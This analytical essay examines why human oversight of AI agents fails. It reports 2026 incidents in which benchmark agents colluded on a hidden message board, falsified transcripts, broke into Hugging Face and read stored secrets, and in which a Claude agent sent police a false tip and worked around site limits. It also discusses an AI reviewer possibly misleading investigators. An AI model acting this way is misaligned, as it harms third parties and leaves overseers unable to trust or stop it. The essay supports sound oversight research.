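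To make review more than a formality, the European guidance suggests that organisations give reviewers enough time and protect them from punishment for overruling the system. It also suggests that auditors check how often reviewers simply agree with the system. In Spain, police officers followed the recommendations of Viogén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. As the EDPS acknowledges, a figure like that may reflect justified trust or a lack of independent judgment. The same is true of the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts.

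One of its suggestions could settle which it is. Airport security uses a technique called Threat Image Projection, which occasionally adds a fictional weapon to an X-ray image and then tells the screener whether they spotted it. This keeps screeners alert by showing them threats more often, and it also measures how many they miss. Anthropic's experiment worked in much the same way, but was meant only to measure. A company could plant harmless fake commands among its developers' real prompts, although developers trying to finish a project might tolerate this less than people whose whole job is screening.

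### Where approval works

Requiring human approval makes most sense for actions that are rare, have serious consequences and can't be undone. If actions are rare, people see fewer prompts and are less likely to get used to them. Serious consequences justify the interruption. And if an action can't be undone, reviewing it afterwards is too late.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could remove nearly all the prompts. At the 0.8% rate of irreversible actions in Anthropic's February study, an agent that takes 500 actions in a day would request approval for 4 instead of 500, so a developer could give each one a few minutes' thought.

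People already distinguish between actions in roughly this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. But people do not always review more carefully when the stakes are high. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

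A person also knows what they meant, which an automated check has to infer. Anthropic found that when its check missed dangerous actions, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asked an agent to "clean up" some work may not have meant it to overwrite the project's history. The user could settle that immediately if the approval prompt included the right question. Even with auto mode as the default, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

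The difficulty is deciding which actions should require approval. If an automated check decides, no person will see the dangerous actions it wrongly passes. Fixed rules, such as always asking before making a payment or deleting a backup, are more predictable but cover only the cases their writers thought of. Using both seems sensible, since the rules still apply when the check fails to recognise a danger.

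One incident at Anthropic shows how an automated check and a human approver could work together. An employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the company's cloud account. The automated check detected the mismatch and blocked the action. A person reviewing a hundred prompts could easily have missed the name of that role. They would have been much less likely to approve the action by mistake if they had seen a single prompt explaining that the employee had asked to read the bills and that the action would grant full control of the account.

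## AI agent incidents of 2026 in which the records could be read

When nobody has to approve an agent's actions, oversight depends on somebody reading the records of what it did. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's servers, and an AI agent at Anthropic sent a false tip to the police. Readable records existed from the start in both cases, but OpenAI took 11 days to begin stopping its agents, and Anthropic took nearly three months to tell the police.

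### Four times to establish

An investigator can narrow down what went wrong by establishing when a record of the conduct first existed, when a person first read it, when somebody understood it, and when somebody stopped the conduct. A long delay before each event indicates a different failure.

| Delay | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| From the conduct to the first record | Opacity, because overseers lacked the facts |
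| From the record to the first reading | Too much to read, or nobody whose job was to read it |
| From reading to understanding | Complexity |
| From understanding to stopping | Autonomy, if overseers tried to stop the system and could not do so in time |

A record may go unread because there was too much material for the staff to get through, which is a problem of complexity. If a short search would have found the record and nobody made one, the organisation is at fault.

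A long delay matters only if it used up time in which the overseer could still have prevented harm. A delay in stopping a problem is also not evidence of autonomy if people understood the problem and left it alone, as the Ontario government did before the Walkerton outbreak.

### Warnings before the break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

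OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the trouble began two months earlier. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. An internal team first read these records around 26 May, about two weeks after the first note, and saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

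On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut the server down 54 days after the first note.

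Missing or unread records cannot explain why eight days passed between the June alert and the shutdown. Autonomy cannot explain it either, because nobody tried to stop the agents during that time. OpenAI does not say why the on-call staff let them keep running. The staff may not have seen what the activity could lead to, which would be a failure of understanding, or they may have seen the risk and accepted it.

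According to OpenAI, the board's existence was still not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Some employees had read the facts, but the people with the most authority to act did not have them. Whether a failure counts as opacity can therefore depend on which overseer is being considered. OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted the tests on 7 July.

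### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents soon started a new board. OpenAI brought in two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate how the agents used it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main board and had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

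OpenAI's report gives most of the times to the minute.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 16:01 | An agent posts the first message on a new board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's servers |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Agents post Hugging Face's credentials on the board |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
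| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's security tool raises an alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |

About 266 hours passed between the first message and the first attempt to stop the runs. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI read the new board in the first 260 of those hours. By 17 July, the agents' messages had been on OpenAI's server for more than a week. That day, the day after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

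Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. As at Knight Capital, cutting the connection did not require a full explanation.

Identifying the attacker required records from both companies. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Hugging Face had seen the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation. Each company lacked a fact that the other had until they shared their findings, so opacity partly caused this part of the delay.

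OpenAI began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert arrived on 19 July. That was quick compared with the previous two months, but during those hours the agents read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and keys, and created an administrator account on OpenAI's systems. This activity is the clearest sign of autonomy in the case, although it came after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

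### Six days with the records

The investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, which are useful evidence even though they may leave out some of a model's reasoning.

Most of the transcripts were many millions of tokens long. Even if each had been only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 50 hours per transcript. Reading all 1,300 would have taken about 31 years of full-time work.

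The board was shorter, with about 63,000 ordinary messages and 6,000 files. At ten seconds a message, one person could read the messages in a little over four weeks. But they were much harder to understand than ordinary prose, because the agents packed them with abbreviations and invented names. One early message ended with "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent had concluded that its assigned software flaw could not produce the result it needed, and was requesting suggestions. A reader would have to study that agent's transcript to learn this.

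Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so the case is partly one of opacity. OpenAI says, however, that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use.

The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Instances of the model directed other instances, searched the records for patterns, and picked out a small number of passages for people to read. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. Wijk and colleagues think the investigation would have been impossible in six days without this help.

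The investigators checked what they could. For example, they reconstructed when each action took place and compared the result with exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 actions. But they often had to trust the model, and they give several reasons for doubting it.

The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One instance left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second instance review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents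 had approved the change.

The more troubling possibility was that the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, might deliberately mislead the investigators. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and these had cooperated with other agents in activity they knew was out of bounds. The investigators worried that reading the transcripts might make the idea of colluding with other agents more prominent to the model. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have. Checking a summary properly would have required reading the long transcripts, which they had given to the model because they could not read them themselves.

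An overseer who relies on an AI critic runs a similar risk, but here the reviewer was the same model as some of the agents it was reviewing. A model from another company might have been less likely to share their flaws, though its errors would have been just as hard to check.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators suspected that something outside the agents had shut them down, but did not find out what.

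Complexity therefore hindered efforts to explain the incident much more than efforts to stop it. Responders understood enough on 19 July to begin shutting down the runs within hours. The independent investigators published their account on 26 August, 38 days after the alert, and still expected it to contain errors.

### The false police tip

In the second incident, on 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the tip form and sent a single message indicating that it might have information about one of the cases.

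Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip, which the police had known nothing about until then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

The police website had a record of the tip as soon as Claude submitted the form. Anthropic must also have had some record, because it discovered the incident without a complaint from the police. Somebody at Anthropic first read that record at some point in the 81 days, and would quickly have seen that sending the police invented information about a murder was wrong. Complexity, in the sense of hard reasoning, is therefore unlikely to have caused the delay.

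The most likely explanation is that nobody had a reason to pick out this transcript, because the task was routine, the model was not taking a cybersecurity test, and nothing broke. Marking the tip as spam kept police detectives from wasting time on it, but also removed the best chance that somebody would ask where it had come from.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms or worked around restrictions on websites and tools. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Fortune describes another case, in which Claude was supposed to stop just before submitting forms on a government website but submitted them. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal effects, and describes most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude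 worked around an obstacle instead of giving up.

Nobody could have stopped the tip by reading about it afterwards, because the action was over once Claude submitted the form. But a quick warning could have limited the harm. If a detective had received the tip, a call from Anthropic the next day would have prevented most of the wasted work, while a call after 81 days might have been too late to prevent any.

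Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This prevents similar tips from those tests even if nobody reads the transcripts.

### Whether better screening would have been enough

Both incidents could be read as simple failures to check the records. On this view, a good automatic search of those records would have found the problem early, and neither autonomy nor complexity made much difference.

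The evidence from Hugging Face mostly supports this. OpenAI thinks its current monitor would have given a day's warning. On 19 July, staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. If they had taken that long after such a warning, they would still have had most of a day to spare. After the incident, OpenAI also searched its old training records, which it could have searched earlier, and found that the agents' attempts to probe their surroundings had become more common during training.

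Finding the new board may not have required a sophisticated monitor. Staff had recognised the earlier board by 27 June, and more than a thousand agents came across the new one while working. A person assigned to check the server for new messages would probably have found it too.

The timing of the alert would still have mattered. If it had come only when the agents first obtained confidential data, at 04:38 on 11 July, staff would have had 26 minutes to stop them from posting Hugging Face's credentials. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real danger within another 30. Even that procedure could have been too slow to prevent the leak. But the procedure would have left ample time to prevent the more serious intrusion, because the agents did not run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers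 for another 11 hours.

Screening also works only if people act on what it finds. The alert on 27 June led staff to work out what the agents were doing, but the run continued. OpenAI's estimate assumes that staff would have responded better in July. It also covers only one known attack, so it does not show how many false alarms the monitor would raise. Staff who receive many false alarms may start to dismiss alerts, much as Anthropic's testers approved prompts without reading them closely.

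Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search found three cases but overlooked a set of transcripts. In August, staff found a fourth case in that set while preparing material for METR. The case dated from January, so its record had gone unread for about seven months.

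Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, which is good evidence that broad screening can work. At one minute per transcript, a person would have needed about 74 years of full-time work to review the 9.2 million, so the review had to be automated. Screening on this scale is a remedy for complexity, but it carries the same risk that the METR and Redwood investigators faced in trusting a model's reading.

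A search also depends on knowing what to look for. Anthropic published the results of the larger search four weeks before it told the police about the tip. That search was for break-ins, so it might not have flagged a false statement on a public form even if it covered the transcript.

Better screening could have shortened the 81 days to one in the case of the police tip, but it could have prevented the submission only if it ran before the action and could block it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that does this. When the classifier detects a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Making the action wait addresses the problem of autonomy, and screening alone does not do that. The classifier might still have missed the tip, since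 that task involved web pages from the start.

The main failure in the attack on Hugging Face was that staff did not read the records. Early screening would probably have been enough to stop the attack if staff had acted on the results. Stopping the tip would have required a block as well as screening. The earlier message board differs from both incidents because staff had read about it and still let it continue.

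| Incident | Facts not recorded | Records not read | Records not understood | Action not halted in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first message board, May to July | Not a known cause | About two weeks | Possibly the main failure, since staff saw no need to stop the run on 27 June | Staff did not try to stop it until 5 July |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | A minor factor, because agents falsified parts of some transcripts | The main failure, lasting almost 11 days | About a day to link the agents to the attack, and weeks to explain it | Five and a half hours from alert to first shutdowns, after the attack had ended |
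| False police tip, July to October | Not a known cause | The main reason for the delay, which lasted up to 81 days | Unlikely, because the tip was easy to understand | The reason nobody prevented it, because the action ended when Claude submitted the form |

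## Whether the three causes are really separate

Sorting an incident into missing facts, misunderstood facts and late action helps only if these are different problems. Some writers treat complexity as a kind of opacity. Others treat autonomy as something that makes opacity worse, or blame the organisation for all three problems.

### A test of separateness

Two properties are separate causes of failure if somebody can change one without changing the other, and doing so makes oversight better or worse.

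A single trial can be misleading. When the machine with the gauge and lever had all three faults, it still failed whichever one the operator repaired, although each fault could make it fail on its own. A property therefore passes the test if changing it affects oversight in at least one realistic setting, even if it has no effect in others.

All three properties meet this standard. The apartment-price experiments varied opacity and complexity independently, and both changes affected how well people guessed the model's predictions. A permission prompt reduces autonomy without changing the command. Few testers in Anthropic's prompt study refused the dangerous command, but without a prompt none of them could have refused it.

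### Eight combinations

If opacity, autonomy and complexity are separate, every combination of them should be possible. The ratings below are relative to a particular overseer, because a system can be opaque to one person and transparent to another.

| Opacity | Complexity | Autonomy | Example | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | The logistic regression that estimated pneumonia risk | A doctor who can see its weights |
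| Low | Low | High | A car's fuel injection controller | The engineers who designed it |
| Low | High | Low | The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis | A mathematician trying to follow it |
| Low | High | High | The automation behind the AWS outage | AWS's engineers |
| High | Low | Low | The two-feature apartment-price model with its weights hidden | A person pricing apartments |
| High | Low | High | The relief valve at Three Mile Island, which had no indicator of its real position | The plant's operators |
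| High | High | Low | An AI tool that estimates the chance of bleeding in a head scan | A radiologist |
| High | High | High | The agents that attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI's staff |

High opacity with low complexity is the hardest combination to find. One of the two examples comes from an experiment in which researchers hid two weights, and the other is a single part of a plant that was complex as a whole. Other cases probably exist, since a company can keep a simple formula secret. But a trained model that is opaque even to its own developers is nearly always complex too.

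None of the examples with low opacity is a large neural network. In practice, a large language model can only be in one of the last two rows, and its overseer can move it between them only by changing how much it does without approval. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use the head-scan tool as an illustration and note that people might have very little part in a fully automated version. That version would belong in the last row, even though the model would be the same.

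Manheim and Homewood contrast fuel injection, which is too fast to oversee in real time, with AI-written changes to complex software, whose effects even the software's developers often do not understand.

### Whether complexity is a kind of opacity

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell's third kind of opacity arises from the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and their scale. Scale is therefore a source of opacity in Burrell's account, but it is also one of the main sources of complexity. In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity relative to what a given person can know. On that definition, a fact that a person cannot work out is as opaque to them as one that somebody has hidden.

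The five-state busy beaver shows how strong this objection is. Someone can have the machine's whole table and still not know when it will stop. If giving an overseer a network's weights does not count as giving them a usable fact, it is fair to ask why giving them the table should.

The best reply is that complexity and opacity have different remedies. With a computer and no new information, the person soon learns when the machine stops. A computer could not have helped the pneumonia researchers in the same way, because their data did not show who had received intensive care, and somebody had to ask the doctors. The overseer's problem is complexity if more time or computing is enough to solve it, and opacity if only new information will.

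This also separates some cases that Wood and Rebera group together as opacity. They describe some systems as opaque in practice, because there are too many connections for a competent person to examine, or because developers retrain the model every few weeks and replace it before anyone can finish a review. More reviewers or a slower schedule would help in both cases. They describe other systems as opaque in principle, such as one that can rewrite its own program while running, so that nobody can be sure afterwards which code ran. Extra reviewers would not help there, but a reliable log of every change would.

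This reply weakens the distinction between opacity and complexity. Nothing is withheld from a developer who has all of a neural network's weights, and interpretability tools work by doing further calculations on those weights and the activations they produce. If such tools eventually succeed, much of what now counts as opacity in neural networks will turn out to have been complexity that nobody yet knew how to work through. The pneumonia network is a case of opacity because its doctors had no such tool. A future doctor with a good tool and the same weights might be able to understand the network in an afternoon.

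The boundary between opacity and complexity depends on the overseer's tools and will move as they improve. But a boundary will remain, because no tool can recover a fact that nobody recorded. Calling both problems opacity does little harm, provided people still ask whether the overseer needs more facts or more help with the facts they have.

### Whether autonomy only magnifies other failures

Wood and Rebera argue that autonomy compounds the risks of opacity. In their hypothetical example, security software wrongly flags an unarmed person, and a human reviewer catches the mistake. They then imagine the same software inside a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. Its users cannot set limits to prevent a mistaken attack, because they do not know what kinds of mistake the software makes. If the weapon is also out of radio range, nobody can call off an attack once it has begun.

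One could conclude that autonomy is not a cause of failure, because the mistake came from the opaque software and autonomy only determined how much damage the mistake did. No one would need to stop an autonomous system that never made mistakes.

However, the example passes the test of separateness, because the software is equally opaque in both versions but oversight works in one and fails in the other. It would also be just as accurate to say that opacity magnifies the effects of autonomy. Suppose a system makes a hidden error in one action out of every 1,000 and takes 100 actions between checks. On average, 0.1 errors build up between checks. That average rises to 1 if errors become ten times as common, or if checks become ten times as rare.

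Autonomy can also make oversight fail when the overseer sees and understands everything. The operator whose lever took three steps to work had an accurate gauge and a correct calculation, and the machine still broke. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial failures, such as those in one type of nuclear reactor, that develop within a few seconds and without warning. A person cannot respond in time, however well they know the plant. Bainbridge concludes that such a plant needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable. With The DAO, by contrast, a delay built into the rules gave people time to undo a theft.

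The objection is partly right, because engineers who understand a system completely can set its limits before it runs, as they do with fuel injection, and then its speed does little harm. Autonomy usually becomes dangerous only when there is a fault nobody foresaw, often because of opacity or complexity. Unforeseen faults also occur because parts break, attackers interfere and users change their minds.

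### Whether the real causes are organisational

In most of the incidents described so far, a better-run organisation would have done better with the same technology. Knight Capital could have written a rule for disconnecting its router, and OpenAI could have assigned someone to read the server's messages. One could argue from this that overseers fail because they lack time, authority or motive, and that the system's properties are a distraction.

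Research on oversight gives this view some support. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that can help or hinder an overseer, and only five of them concern the design of the system. The others include exhaustion, training, time pressure and conflicts between roles. For example, a hiring manager may also have to catch unfairness in an AI system that ranks applicants. These two jobs conflict if correcting the unfairness requires interviewing people who look weaker on paper. An overseer who has to file a report after every override may leave known errors uncorrected to avoid the paperwork. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) likewise includes time, resources and clear roles among an overseer's needs.

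Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. The system had already finished grading, and the participants had the answers, the grades and a sample solution. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops did not measure how many errors people caught, so they are evidence of how people experience oversight more than of how well it works.

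Limits on time and authority fit fairly easily into the three causes. An employer who halves the time for reading a log makes the log more complex for its reader, because complexity depends on what someone can work out in the time available. A company that forbids its staff to stop a system makes the system autonomous for them, even if a director could switch it off. Gaube and colleagues warn about arrangements like this, which make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it. In both examples the organisation causes the complexity or autonomy, which still defeats oversight in the usual way.

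Motive does not fit under opacity, autonomy or complexity. An overseer can have the facts, understand them and be able to act, and still prefer not to. The Ontario government ignored its own staff's warning about drinking water, and no change to the water system's opacity, autonomy or complexity would have altered that. Motive is the goal condition, and by the test of separateness it is a separate cause, as is attention. Faas and colleagues similarly argue that understanding and control are not enough for effective oversight if the overseer is not motivated and engaged.

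But good management cannot replace the other remedies. The doctors in the pneumonia project were skilled and cared about their patients, but neither skill nor care would have shown them the asthma rule inside the neural network. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Employers can shorten shifts to allow for this limit, but they cannot avoid it by hiring different people.

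### When a safeguard adds complexity

A repair often changes more than its designers intended, which makes the test of separateness harder to run on real systems. One possible reason, from Perrow's theory of accidents, is that every safeguard is another part that can interact with all the existing parts. Adding ten safeguards to a system with 1,000 parts creates 10,045 new pairs of parts, and designers have to consider whether any of those pairs could interact dangerously.

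The AWS outage began with a complicated fault, a clash between enactors, which could not have happened if AWS had run only one. But AWS would probably have been unwise to rely on a single enactor, because then even a simple fault in it would have stopped the updates.

Bainbridge noticed a similar problem with alarms. Operators need them, but a mass of flashing red lights confuses more than it helps. An alarm can also fail without anyone noticing, so Bainbridge suggests that some systems may need "alarms on alarms".

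Automation can also add opacity. Bainbridge points out that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank starts to leak and a controller keeps the level steady by letting in more water. The operator's gauge shows a normal level until the inlet is fully open, and by the time the level starts to fall, the leak is too large to control. A person adjusting the inlet by hand would have noticed that the tank needed more and more water. Bainbridge's remedy is for the automation to monitor what it controls for unusual movements, which adds another part to the system.

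In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) use "irony" in Bainbridge's sense of a solution that makes the problem bigger. They apply the term to training, procedures and design as well as to automation.

### When handing over work weakens the overseer

Bainbridge's best-known argument is that operators who spend years watching an automated process get little practice at running it, so their physical skills and their knowledge of how the process behaves both fade. They then have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

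The operator also lacks an up-to-date understanding of the process. Bainbridge describes operators of manual plants who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

The problem may not show in the first generation of supervisors, because they learned the work by hand and still have some of the skill, which their successors will lack. Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. The systems that fail least often may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. A simulator can teach general strategies, but it cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of.

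If Bainbridge is right, greater autonomy makes a system more complex for its overseer, even if the system's design and records stay the same.

### Testing the argument on programmers

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested part of this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short programs with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full correct code on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors in it.

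Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without. The gap reported in the paper, 4.15 points out of 27, is closer to 15 percentage points than to the 17% it states. The difference was statistically significant and about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which was not significant, though four people ran out of time on the second program, all of them in the group without AI.

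The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill that people who oversee AI-written code particularly need. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
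| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

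These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. But the table is a reason to doubt that using AI always weakens understanding.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but he criticizes the study on several points. About half of the AI group spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code, and the others were about 25% faster than people without AI. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was already old. Goedecke also argues that people who work faster may learn more overall. If AI users learn three-quarters as much from each task, they learn the same amount overall by doing a third more tasks. This is a reasonable point about a programmer's general education, but it is less reassuring about oversight,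 because someone responsible for a particular program needs to understand that program, and experience of many others only partly substitutes for that.

The experiment tested whether people gained a new skill, while Bainbridge mainly claims that people lose skills they already have. The experiment therefore supports the worry about the next generation of supervisors more than the one about the present generation. The quiz came straight after the task, so it did not measure what people remembered later.

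In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying oversight by testing whether people understood their own programs. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users could see all their code, read summaries of what the agent had done and reject any change.

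Students with the agent built more accurate games in less time, but scored more than 0.8 of a standard deviation lower on twelve questions about their own code. Careful review helped only partly. The seven students who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78%, which was still below the chatbot group's average, while the six who let changes through automatically averaged 62%. The careful students also knew more to begin with.

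Some of the questions tested memory, since students could see only selected pieces of their code, while an overseer would normally have the whole program open. Students who had used the agent did not do clearly worse on the questions closest to an overseer's work, which were about what would happen if a piece of code changed. They were also slightly better at adding features to their games without the agent, because they started from better code. But among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse.

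AI help with reading code may not make up for the loss either. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), an AI assistant did not improve people's understanding of code. People using it reacted 11.2% more slowly to a signal while they worked, a sign of greater mental effort, but they did not report working harder.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that people understand work less well when they hand it over, even if they can see all of it. But the tasks were short, and most participants were students or recruits with no stake in the result. None of the experiments followed experienced programmers for years, as a full test of Bainbridge's argument would require.

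### What kind of separateness survives

Opacity, autonomy and complexity defeat oversight in different ways and need different remedies, but they are not independent. Training a larger model adds both unlabelled numbers and interacting parts, so opacity and complexity rise together. Larger models are also usually more capable, and people are more willing to let a capable model act alone. People then lose skill, which may make the model harder for them to understand.

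Opacity, autonomy and complexity are difficult to measure separately by comparing AI systems in use, because a system that is high in one is usually high in the others. Researchers have to change one property deliberately and check whether the others also change. Balepur and colleagues kept the games' code visible but had an agent write it, and understanding fell. If they had recorded only whether the games worked, the agent would have looked like an improvement.

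These three causes also do not explain every failure of oversight. An overseer who has the facts, understands them and could stop the system may still fail to do so because they are paying attention to something else or have a reason to let it run.
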